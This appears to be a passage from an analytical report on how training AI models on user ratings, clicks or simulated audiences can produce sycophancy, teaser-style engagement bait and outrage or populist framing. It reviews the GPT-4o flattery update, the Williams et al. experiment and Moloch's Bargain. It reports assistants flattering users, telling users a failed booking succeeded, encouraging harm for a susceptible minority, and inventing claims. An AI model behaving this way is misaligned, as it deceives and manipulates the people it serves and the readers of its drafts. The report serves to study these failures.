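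Testers could measure the response to request B without much new work. Tsirtsis and colleagues collected five answers from each model for every tweet and request, and they have published their code. Testers would need to analyse the "more engaging" answers separately and count the accusations that were not in the original tweets. They should also test a version that says "more engaging for a general audience". Those words seem to have made a model's picks milder, and if they have as large an effect on its drafts, users could easily add them to their requests.

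## Flattery and teaser offers in ChatGPT, 2025 and 2026

An assistant can also pick up habits that users didn't ask for, as ChatGPT did at least twice. In April 2025, an update made it flatter users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company traced the problem largely to training on users' ratings. In March 2026, users complained that ChatGPT was ending its answers with clickbait-like offers, and the cause is still uncertain. Training on user approval could similarly lead an assistant to suggest outrage, although neither episode involved drafts for other people to read.

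### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Friday 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described the new version as "more proactive" and better at guiding conversations. Users soon complained about its absurd praise. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that when one of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

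AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or helpful. It covers more than praise. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists "fueling anger" among the update's effects, along with validating doubts and urging impulsive actions. That is the closest the episode came to outrage, but OpenAI was describing the effect on the user in conversation, and it gave no examples or counts.

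The company also explained that it scores each response during training with several reward signals. Some reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In simplified form:

total reward = w₁ × primary signal + w₂ × user ratings + other signals

OpenAI hasn't published the weights, w₁ and w₂, but invented numbers can show their effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the frank answer scores higher overall, 7.1 to 6.9. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, so training pushes the model towards flattery even though the primary signal still favours the frank answer.

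Besides the ratings, the update included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that several of the changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused trouble in combination. It believed that together they had weakened the primary signal that limited sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, give a simpler account, in which OpenAI's teams found they had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked.

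OpenAI had relied on users' preferences well before April. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, describes the method. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side and asked which they preferred. OpenAI trained a model to predict these choices, then trained the chatbot to give answers that the model scored highly. Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on these signals did little better on internal tests of science or reasoning. But the approach increased the number of daily users, a rise that one person who worked on the model called "wow". Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

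### Why the tests missed it

The update had generally done well in OpenAI's automated tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. Users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Only the "vibe check", in which experts chat with a model and judge how it behaves, raised doubts. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

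Accounts of the vibe check differ. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some had felt the model was slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. Employees told them the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI gave good metrics more weight than the experts' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

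The A/B test was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal, and a model trained to win users' approval should do well when users judge it. People may also tire of flattery that they enjoy at first. Fortune quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper's guess that flattering answers "probably win a side-by-side" but that users hate flattery when it is everywhere. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI similarly said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

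The problem continued after the withdrawal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Those updates included the March version, which the company had just restored. OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

In December 2025, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to the Journal report. OpenAI says it has adjusted its training so that user feedback does not have too much influence. Other companies' models flatter users too. Willison, in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, quotes 2026 figures from Anthropic on conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. Anthropic's classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

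### An earlier experiment with simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what training on user ratings could do to an AI assistant. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Language models played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers trained the assistant to give more answers like those with good ratings and fewer like those with bad ones, then repeated this with the updated assistant.

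They tested this in four situations: therapy-style conversations, bookings that failed because of an error, advice on whether to do something harmful, and questions about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The assistant encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and it told others that a failed booking had succeeded. On politics, it tended to agree with users from the start, and it learned to agree strongly even with extreme views. The politics result is the closest to campaign writing, though the simulated users asked questions rather than requesting drafts.

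The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that only some users would reward harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users did, the assistant learned to give them that encouragement while still giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It could tell them apart because the background information described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The researchers report that the result did not rely on that exact description.

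An average over all users could easily hide such behaviour. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change in the trained models, including those that encouraged every user who wanted encouragement.

Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding safety data had little effect on the therapy conversations, even at as much as 75% of the training data, but it improved scores on standard tests. The researchers also used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of making them, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

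Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble, and they call their harmful-advice setup unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in Llama and Google's Gemma 2 models. Their results show that training on ratings can teach a model this behaviour, but not how often real people would reward it.

The GPT-4o update supplied some of that missing evidence, since real users' ratings also appear to have pushed a model towards telling people what they liked to hear. It was a less controlled test because OpenAI had changed several things at once, and it doesn't show that a commercial model learned to single out susceptible users. OpenAI said only that ChatGPT's memory of a user had made sycophancy worse in some cases, and that it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

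### Teaser endings in March 2026

On 7 March 2026, Reddit users shared examples of ChatGPT teasers meant to get them to ask another question. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* quotes one from the end of an answer about the wolf cut, a shaggy hairstyle. It mentioned "one very specific mistake" that could ruin the cut but didn't name it, so the user had to ask. With an ordinary offer, such as "I can also suggest a version for thin hair", the user knows what they would get.

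Later that month, someone about to join the AI safety organisation Apollo Research posted *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The post describes a small test in which eight models answered randomly selected questions from a standard test set, without any system prompt. GPT-5 mini classified the answers, and the author corrected three that it had wrongly labelled as bait. After this, none of the 864 answers counted as bait. The author also found none in 450 answers from GPT-5 models to "How can I rake my yard?", a question that had often produced bait on the ChatGPT website.

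Offers of extra work were much more common:

| Model | Answers tested | Offered extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 135 | 6.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 126 | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 70.6% |

Some of these samples are very small. Claude Opus 4.6 made an offer in six of 33 answers, so its true rate could be from about 9% to 34%. But chance can't explain the gap between the two GPT-5.4 models and the others.

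A drafting assistant could use such an offer to suggest outrage framing that the user didn't ask for. The table shows that some models make offers in most of their answers, but an offer to shorten a post would count the same as an offer to make it angrier. The questions were also not specifically about drafting.

### System prompt or training?

The author argues that the bait came from the system prompt that OpenAI used on the ChatGPT website. The bait never appeared in the tests without a system prompt. It also seemed to start in several models at once, which would be odd if each had learned it separately in training. It stopped suddenly too, since on 16 March the author could still get bait by asking about raking, but on 17 March this no longer worked. A company can change a system prompt much faster than it can retrain several models, and OpenAI had changed its system prompt on the Sunday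 night of the GPT-4o episode.

OpenAI announced in a single sentence on 16 March that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant "reduces teaser-style phrasing", with examples such as "You'll never believe…". The date fits the author's observation, but OpenAI gave no cause. In January, OpenAI had labelled a change to an earlier model's personality as a system prompt update. The March announcement has no such label, which is weak evidence against the author's explanation. The announcement also names only one model, whereas the author believed OpenAI had fixed several.

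The timing is also uncertain. The author inferred from Twitter posts when the bait began, and calls this part "pretty speculative". Newser's *Chatbots Are Trapping Us With Endless Engagement Prompts* (2025) summarises a magazine article that described similar behaviour the previous September, when ChatGPT kept offering one reporter ever-faster headache cures. So the behaviour began before March 2026, though it may have become more common then.

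Another possible cause is an update to GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March, four days before the Reddit discussion. OpenAI said the update reduced "unnecessary dead ends" in conversation and reflected user feedback. Training a model to avoid dead ends might teach it to end its replies with a hook, but OpenAI did not say how it made the change.

The test did not isolate the effect of the system prompt, which would have required running the same models with and without ChatGPT's prompt. Comparing them with the website also introduces other differences, such as memory. The test doesn't rule out occasional bait either. GPT-5.3 Chat, probably the closest of the eight models to the one OpenAI corrected, produced no bait in 126 answers, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.4%.

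OpenAI's examples of teaser-style phrasing include "If you want…", which could also begin an ordinary offer. By that standard, some of the offers in the table might count as teasers.

A habit can also come from training and still appear mostly under one system prompt. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case, found when the company investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality with its own system prompt. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 80 times as many as any other response. Someone comparing answers with and without the prompt might reasonably have blamed the prompt rather than training.

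Training also contributed. OpenAI had used a reward signal to encourage the Nerdy style, and this signal tended to give higher scores to answers with creature metaphors. Mentions of goblins then rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt as in answers with it. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor.

The teaser evidence is different because the teasers disappeared completely without a system prompt, so the prompt may well have been necessary. But training could also have contributed. The tested models already made plain offers without any instruction, and a new line in the prompt might have turned those offers into teasers. The author similarly suggests that an effect of earlier training could have made teasers easy to trigger by accident. A test of the underlying model therefore can't establish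 how a drafting assistant's "Proofread" button will behave. Testers would need to use the finished product with its system prompt.

### How user approval could teach outrage

Suppose the library campaigner asks ChatGPT to make the post more engaging and gets two versions to compare. One opens with the Saturday story hour, and the other accuses the council of stealing from children. The campaigner picks the accusation because it is punchier, and OpenAI receives that choice at once. A neighbour who finds the post unfair and a councillor who stops reading it will see it on Facebook, where they can't rate ChatGPT's work. A reward model trained only on users' choices would not reflect their objections.

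Users would not need a strong preference for angry drafts. Developers commonly train reward models on comparisons with this formula:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If users choose the punchier draft 60% of the time, the reward model will learn to score it about 0.41 higher. An assistant trained only to get the highest score would write the punchier draft every time, even for the 40% of users who would have chosen the other one. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits this effect but doesn't keep the rate at 60%. Piper's guess about flattery includes a similar step, in which flattery wins individual comparisons and then appears everywhere.

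Outrage might also be harder to correct than flattery. ChatGPT's users noticed the flattery and complained so quickly that OpenAI acted within two days. The resident would notice an angry post's likes more easily than the harm it did. Giving more weight to long-term user satisfaction, as OpenAI promised, could account for the resident's later regret, but not for the post's effect on its readers.

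This route to outrage is an inference that neither episode tested. The GPT-4o ratings were for ChatGPT's answers in general, and the LessWrong test didn't involve user ratings. The main uncertainty is whether users prefer angrier drafts. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study usually preferred the AI's calmer paragraphs to their own, so training on their choices might teach an assistant to be calmer.

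But even a small minority of users who preferred angry drafts, such as campaigners whose angry posts have done well, could have an effect. In the simulated therapy conversations, an assistant learned to treat 2% of users differently, so an assistant might also learn to offer angry drafts only to people who reward them. Most users would see no change in their own drafts, but the angry posts would still reach that minority's followers.

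## A model trained to win over simulated audiences

A developer could train an assistant on audience feedback instead of user approval, and a cheap way to get that feedback is to have a second model play the readers. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, October 2025) tested this with sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. The simulated readers usually chose the models' text slightly more often after training, and the campaign messages contained more populist language. The experiment did not measure anger, and populist language was the closest thing to outrage that it did measure. The increase was small, and about a quarter of the campaign messages already contained such language before training.

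The paper later appeared at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* traces the paper's title to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition as a race to the bottom.

### Two drafts and twenty readers

In each contest, a model wrote two drafts from a product description, a political candidate's biography or a news article. The instructions for campaign messages were to make the text "as compelling as possible" while staying faithful to the biography. For posts, they were to aim for the most likes while staying faithful to the facts. Neither set of instructions included anything about anger or opponents. They resemble requests B and C for the library post, with an added demand for accuracy.

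GPT-4o mini then played 20 readers, one at a time. In each role it read both drafts, gave its thoughts and chose one. According to *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, a summary in the AI newsletter The Batch, the roles came from a dataset of popular film characters. The paper's examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

El and Zou used the results to fine-tune two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in two ways. The first, rejection fine-tuning, discards the losing draft and trains the model to write the winner:

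loss = − average of log P(winning draft | source material)

P is the probability that the model assigns to the draft, so reducing the loss makes similar text more likely in future. The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the readers' comments:

loss = − average of log P(winning draft | source material) − λ × average of log P(comments | reader's profile, source material, both drafts)

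The number λ sets how much the comments count. A comment can contain information that a vote doesn't, for instance that a reader found one pitch vague.

Each training run took one or two hours on a single graphics processor. A political campaign or a small marketing firm could easily afford that.

### Populist language before and after

El and Zou had GPT-4o check each text for several kinds of undesirable content. It found populist language in 26.7% of the untrained Qwen model's campaign messages. The figure was 30.0% after training on the winning drafts and 29.9% after training on the comments as well. The increase from 26.7% to 30.0% is about three more populist messages per 100, or 12.5% in relative terms.

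In one example, the untrained model introduced a candidate as a father of three and a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training, it wrote a message attacking the "radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The second version is close to outrage framing because it has a culprit and a wrong, neither of which the instructions had asked for. But the example doesn't include the candidate's biography, so the phrase about the left could have been the candidate's own.

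A modest preference among the readers could produce an increase of this size. If each draft has a 26.7% chance of being populist, both drafts will be populist in about 7% of pairs and exactly one in about 39%. Populist drafts would then need to win about 58% of the mixed pairs to make up 30% of the winners, since 7 + 0.58 × 39 is roughly 30. If 20 readers vote independently and the majority decides, each reader needs to favour the populist draft only about 52% of the time. The real preference was probably stronger, because two drafts about the same candidate will often both be populist or both not, which leaves fewer mixed pairs. The calculation also assumes that the trained model copies the mix of winners exactly.

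The table gives the results for text feedback, with the relative change in brackets.

| Content found by GPT-4o | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Populist language in campaign messages | 26.7% → 29.9% (+12%) | 23.0% → 25.0% (+9%) |
| "Disinformation" in campaign messages | 5.7% → 7.2% (+27%) | 5.1% → 6.4% (+26%) |
| "Disinformation" in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% (+189%) | 7.8% → 5.5% (−29%) |
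| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% (+16%) | 1.0% → 1.4% (+40%) |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% (+40%) | 2.3% → 2.6% (+14%) |

The largest relative changes were in the rarest kinds of content. Training nearly tripled disinformation in Qwen's posts but reduced it in Llama's. The trained Qwen model still produced less of it than the trained Llama model.

Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. The percentages fit a test of 1,024 texts per run. If that is the number, Qwen's 16% increase in unsafe encouragement is a rise from about 16 posts to 19. El and Zou ran each test three times, and one of the untrained runs had a higher rate than two of the trained ones. The 14% increase for Llama's sales pitches may also be due to chance. Two of the three untrained runs and two of the three trained runs had the same rate, 2.54%, and most of the increase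 comes from one untrained run with an unusually low rate.

The populism result is sturdier. For Qwen, every trained run had a higher rate than every untrained run, with either training method.

### The figures in the abstract

The abstract pairs each gain with a harm, as in "a 4.9% gain in vote share" alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. In two of the three areas, the gain and the harm came from different training runs:

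| Area | Gain, and where it came from | Harm, and where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3%, Llama trained on winners | 14.0% more deceptive marketing, Llama trained on winners and comments |
| Elections | 4.9%, Llama trained on winners and comments | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism, Qwen trained on winners |
| Social media | 7.5%, Qwen trained on winners and comments | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more harmful encouragement, Qwen trained on winners and comments |

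The version of the abstract on the ICML website has the same figures. Pairing each gain with the harm from the same model would not always make the results look milder. The Llama model that gained 4.9% in elections produced 26.2% more disinformation, which is worse than the abstract says, but only 8.5% more populism. The Qwen model that produced 12.5% more populism gained only 2.4% in elections. In sales, the Llama model that gained 6.3% produced only 5.7% more misrepresentation.

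The correct pairs also weaken the idea that more populism led to more votes, because Llama won more votes than Qwen with a smaller increase in populism. El and Zou do show a link between gains and harms in one figure, but it includes only cases in which both increased, so it can't establish that the two are generally linked.

The gains and harms are also in different units. A "4.9% gain" means that simulated voters chose the trained model's message over the untrained model's in 54.9% of comparisons, 4.9 percentage points above half. The harms are relative increases, which look much larger when the starting rate is low. For Qwen's posts, the abstract reports 7.5% more engagement and 188.6% more disinformation, which are increases of 7.5 and 3.1 percentage points.

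Nobody sold a real product or cast a real vote. Each simulated shopper had to buy one of two products, and each simulated voter had to support one of two candidates. If the library campaigner tested two posts this way, the angry one might win even among readers who wouldn't reply to the consultation after reading either post.

### What the labels counted

The experiment defines "disinformation" narrowly. GPT-4o judged whether a text introduced numbers or other quantitative claims that were not in the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. That is a serious mistake in a news report, but most people would call it disinformation only if it were deliberate.

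Invented accusations matter more for outrage than altered numbers. The disinformation label should catch a model changing the library deadline from 14 March to 15 March, but it would miss the claim that the council "is counting on us not to notice", because that contains no number. The experiment could therefore have missed many invented motives, and its figures don't show whether training made them more common.

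To identify populism, GPT-4o checked for "charged populist language", such as "take back" and "the system is broken". A candidate who promised to "fight for the people" could count as populist without blaming anybody. A message accusing a rival of betraying veterans might not count, though it would clearly be outrage framing. El and Zou see populism as a problem partly because it tends to divide society into "us" and "them", but they acknowledge that it can reflect genuine public feeling.

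The researchers checked each label by hand on only 20 texts. For populism, the human judged ten of them non-populist. GPT-4o wrongly labelled two of those ten populist, an error rate of 20%, and agreed with the human on all the other texts. If that rate held for all of Qwen's messages, only about 8 in every 100 would have been populist before training, and GPT-4o would have wrongly labelled another 18 populist. Ten texts are far too few to establish the rate. A constant error rate also wouldn't create an increase where there was none, so the check casts more doubt on the level of populism than on the direction of the change.

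They disagreed about unsafe encouragement in four of the 20 texts. GPT-4o found this content in fewer than 2% of posts, so even a few mistakes per thousand could change the result.

### A different set of readers

Because film characters are unusual stand-ins for voters, El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. GPT-4o mini also simulated these readers. They again chose the trained models' text more often, but harmful content increased less consistently. It rose in 13 comparisons and fell in seven, whereas with the film characters it had risen in 18 of 20. On average, unsafe encouragement fell slightly and disinformation in campaign messages did not change.

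Populism was an exception. It increased for both models with both training methods, by 14 to 17% for Llama and 22 to 25% for Qwen. El and Zou suggest that populist language may appeal to many kinds of people, while the effect of other tactics depends on a reader's outlook and experience. Alternatively, GPT-4o mini may favour this style of campaign message whichever character it plays. El and Zou also say that a simulated audience may favour text that matches its own style. Models can also exaggerate the people they imitate. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* found this with toxicity in role-play tests.

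The repeat also gave a second set of results for the untrained models, which should have been about the same as the first because an untrained model hasn't learned from either audience. But the untrained Llama model's rate of populism in messages was 23.0% in one experiment and 20.9% in the other, a difference as large as the effect of training. Its rate of disinformation in posts was 7.8% in one and 5.9% in the other. Something besides training evidently affected these figures by about two percentage points. Comparisons within each experiment are still useful, but the small variation between repeated runs makes them look more precise than they are.

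El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones. This comparison can't show whether messages became more populist because the models were trained on drafts chosen by vote, or because fine-tuning itself can weaken a model's tendency to follow instructions such as "stay faithful". Also training a model on drafts picked at random, ignoring the votes, would have helped to separate the two causes. If its messages had become just as populist, the cause would have been the fine-tuning itself. General damage of that kind would not easily explain why Llama invented fewer numbers in its posts, but it remains a possible cause of the populism.

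The researchers also trained GPT-4o mini, so that the same model wrote the messages and simulated the audience. It gained 6 to 8 points in sales with the film characters, but its results for posts ranged from a gain of 1.7 points to a loss of 1.0. There are no election results because OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected the campaign data as unsafe.

### An earlier model that learned to be negative

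Coppolillo, Cinus and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement-Driven Content Generation with Large Language Models*, had already trained a model on a simulated audience, but with a formula in place of readers. They gave each user in a social network an opinion between 0 (against a topic) and 1 (in favour). A classifier placed each post on the same scale according to its sentiment. A user who saw the post engaged with it if

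|post's position − user's opinion| ≤ 0.2

A post at 0.3 would therefore attract users with opinions between 0.1 and 0.5. When someone engaged, their followers saw the post too, and the process continued until nobody new engaged. The model's reward was

reward = √(reading-level score × number of users who engaged)

The reading-level score was meant to discourage gibberish. But it estimates the school grade a reader needs to understand a text, so the formula gave harder texts a higher reward.

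The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, and with the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model. The model completed the sentence "Cats are the most…" for simulated networks of users. It soon came close to the maximum possible engagement when most users liked cats, and it learned, more slowly, to write negatively when most disliked them. Models without this training, including GPT-4o, did about as well with the cat lovers but much worse with the other groups.

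The same thing happened with real networks of Twitter users who had discussed Brexit and Italy's 2016 constitutional referendum. In the part of the Brexit network that favoured staying in the EU, the model learned to write negatively about Brexit. One of its posts listed trade barriers, lost access to the single market and lost jobs, without blaming anyone.

The model is unlikely to have learned outrage in particular from this formula. "Brexit will cost jobs" and "The liars behind Brexit are stealing our jobs" would score about the same if the classifier gave them the same sentiment and they were equally hard to read. The classifier was also a crude measure of opinion, because it could count a cheerful post about staying in the EU as support for leaving.

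Coppolillo and colleagues' results were all simulated. Using the formula, they estimated that the job-losses post would engage 32% of the whole network, while a real tweet for the same side would engage 49%. For the other side, the estimates were 37% for the model's post and 36% for the real tweet.

The main lesson for drafting is that a model can drop its usual cheerfulness if it is rewarded for matching the audience's mood. An assistant trained on reactions from people who already oppose the library cut might learn to write gloomily about the council. It might also learn to accuse the council if accusations earned more reward than gloomy writing.

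### Do harmful posts win?

El and Zou describe their result as success "at the cost of alignment", meaning that the models won by behaving in ways their developers would not want. Other simulations suggest that this trade-off depends on the contest's rules and the audience.

In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten AI agents competed in a tournament for karma, the points that Reddit users earn when others like their posts. The agents that picked the least harmful content finished at the top, and nine of the ten would have earned more without their harmful picks. But agents chose harmful content 63% of the time in the round after the tournament removed their content as a punishment, compared with 35% after a round without a removal. The agents picked content rather than writing it, so the results don't show what they would have written.

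AI readers don't always reward hostility either. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) studied a social network of AI agents. Accounts that posted toxic content got more engagement overall than accounts that didn't. Yet 80% of the accounts that posted toxic content got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, so toxicity probably didn't make most of them popular. The other 20% got far more engagement on their toxic posts. A model trained on reactions to that 20% could learn to favor toxicity much more than one trained on reactions to the rest.

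### Human readers

El and Zou tested one of their trained models on people. They recruited 40 participants online and showed each of them about 25 pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and the other after. Excluding two people who failed attention checks, participants chose the trained model's description 520 out of 925 times, or 56.2%. The simulated shoppers had chosen it 55.9% of the time.

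The match is impressive, and it shows that training on simulated readers can produce text that real people prefer. The match is less precise than it looks, because the statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent when they came from 38 people judging 49 products. The participants also only said which description would make them more likely to buy, without spending any money.

The survey didn't cover campaign messages or posts, so it can't show that people prefer the more populist versions. No published study appears to have repeated those parts of the experiment with human readers. The earlier research on shares gives some reason to expect populist posts to do well on social media, but sharing a post is a different decision from choosing between two candidates.

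Dong and colleagues used real reactions for training, though not for testing. They fine-tuned a model on the most-liked comments under Brazilian YouTube videos about climate change. Its new comments had a predicted popularity score of 7.25, compared with 2.20 for a model trained on randomly chosen comments. They based the prediction on similarity to existing comments, so it may partly measure how well the model had copied its training data. They also noticed that one version of the model wrote with more detail and rhetorical intensity.

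Training on real engagement also has risks. *RLNVR* (2025) proposes a method for doing so, but warns that a model trained only on engagement may learn to write sensational or controversial posts. The method therefore adds quality requirements to the reward and includes human review of the results.

Human readers might also discourage some of the harms seen in the simulations. El and Zou point out that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented facts. One of their trained models described a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention the material, and a customer who received a plastic one could complain. A neighbour who had received the council's letter about Saturday hours would know that the council wasn't hiding the plan. A simulated Dorothy from Kansas couldn't know that, and might well vote for the post claiming the plan was being hidden.

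## Meta's advert writer trained on clicks

Meta trained a drafting assistant, AdLlama, on the clicks of real Facebook users instead of simulated readers. It suggests alternative wordings for adverts. In a 2024 trial, advertisers who had AdLlama got a click rate about 6.7% higher than those who had an earlier model. The trial did not measure whether the suggestions were angrier. The closest evidence comes from news headlines, where training on clicks led one model to use the word "shocking" in 44% of its headlines.

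### What the advertiser sees

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta built and tested the AdLlama model. It worked inside Text Generation, a feature of the software businesses use to set up Facebook adverts. The advertiser types a text, such as an invitation to visit a bookshop at the weekend, and the model offers several variations. The advertiser can edit them, ignore them or ask for more, and can choose up to five for Facebook to show.

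The feature offers variations as alternatives and doesn't silently edit the advertiser's text. An advertiser who uses it wants different wording, and probably more customers, but hasn't asked for any particular emotion. If a variation accused somebody of wrongdoing, the model would have suggested outrage without being asked to.

The first version of the feature, released in November 2023, was trained to imitate a larger Llama 2 model's rewrites of existing adverts. The larger model followed instructions such as "make clear", "empathize" and "pose as a question". A second version was also trained on rewrites by human contractors. The researchers made AdLlama by training this second version further on click data.

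### Seven million pairs

Before the AI feature, advertisers could submit several of their own texts for the same advert. The picture, title and targeting stayed the same, so Jiang and colleagues attribute any difference in click rate (clicks divided by views) to the text. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views. From these they made about 7 million pairs and marked the text with the higher click rate in each pair as preferred.

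Suppose a broadband company had tried these two texts:

> Your broadband company has been cheating loyal customers for years, and it thinks you're too lazy to leave. Prove it wrong today.

> Many people pay more for broadband once their first contract ends. Compare your bill with our prices in two minutes.

If 12 of every 1,000 viewers click on the angry text and 10 of every 1,000 click on the calm one, the pair records only that the angry text won. The data don't show whether the two extra people wanted cheaper broadband or were curious about the accusation, or whether they regretted clicking. They also don't show what the 988 people who saw the angry text and didn't click thought of the company. Jung and An (2026) point out in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* that readers may dislike clickbait and still click it. Even for the advertiser, a click is mainly a stand-in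 for a purchase. Jiang and colleagues used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a reliable signal.

The pair also omits the size of the difference, but that probably matters less. Jung and An trained models on headline tests from the news site Upworthy. A model that learned only which headline had won predicted the winner of new pairs 85.5% of the time, and a model that learned from the full counts of views and clicks did so 87.4% of the time. Neither kind of data includes people's reasons for clicking.

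Some of the recorded wins will be due to luck. With 2,000 views each, click rates of 1.2% and 1.0% mean 24 clicks and 20. Even if those were the true rates for the angry and calm texts, the calm one would get at least as many clicks about three times in ten. Facebook's system also tests the texts and favours the ones that perform best, so the two versions may not reach the same mix of people or run at the same times. Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, warns that outside factors such as time trends can affect both the content and the outcome in such data. A model could then learn their effects as if they were effects of wording.

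### From pairs to a score

The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model with the same formula that developers commonly use for chatbot ratings:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two advert texts, and r is the reward model's score for a text. P is the predicted probability that y₁ has the higher click rate, so the clicks of thousands of people replace one rater's choice. If the angry broadband text scores 0.5 and the calm one 0.2, the angry text has a 57% chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores to reduce

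loss = − average of log P(winner beats loser | x)

If angry texts win more often than they lose, their scores will tend to rise.

The finished reward model picked the winner in about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Jung and An's results were far higher, but they tested their models only on pairs with clearly different click rates, while Meta's filters did not exclude near-ties. Even a weak preference can affect everything the assistant writes, as with chatbot ratings.

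In the next stage, the assistant wrote variations, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the assistant to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref) − α × length(y)

Here y is a variation that the assistant, π, writes for the prompt x. KL measures how far the assistant's word probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, π_ref, normally the model that training started from. Length is the number of tokens, and β and α set the size of the two penalties. The researchers added the length penalty because the model tended to write too much.

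Neither penalty is about tone. In an invented example, β is 0.1 and α is 0.002. The angry broadband text has 30 tokens and a drift of 1, so it gets 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.06 = 0.34. The calm one has 25 tokens and no drift, so it gets 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. The drift penalty discourages anger only if the reference model rarely writes angrily, and even then a large enough expected gain in clicks outweighs the penalty.

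With too much of this training, the adverts became repetitive or irrelevant even as their scores kept rising. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) had reported a similar problem in *Clickbait?*, where rewarding a model for sensational headlines produced unnatural phrases. Jiang and colleagues used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human judgements to choose a version of AdLlama from before the decline. These checks help to catch nonsense but are less useful against outrage, because if angry adverts get more clicks, the second reward model will score them higher too.

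### The 2024 trial

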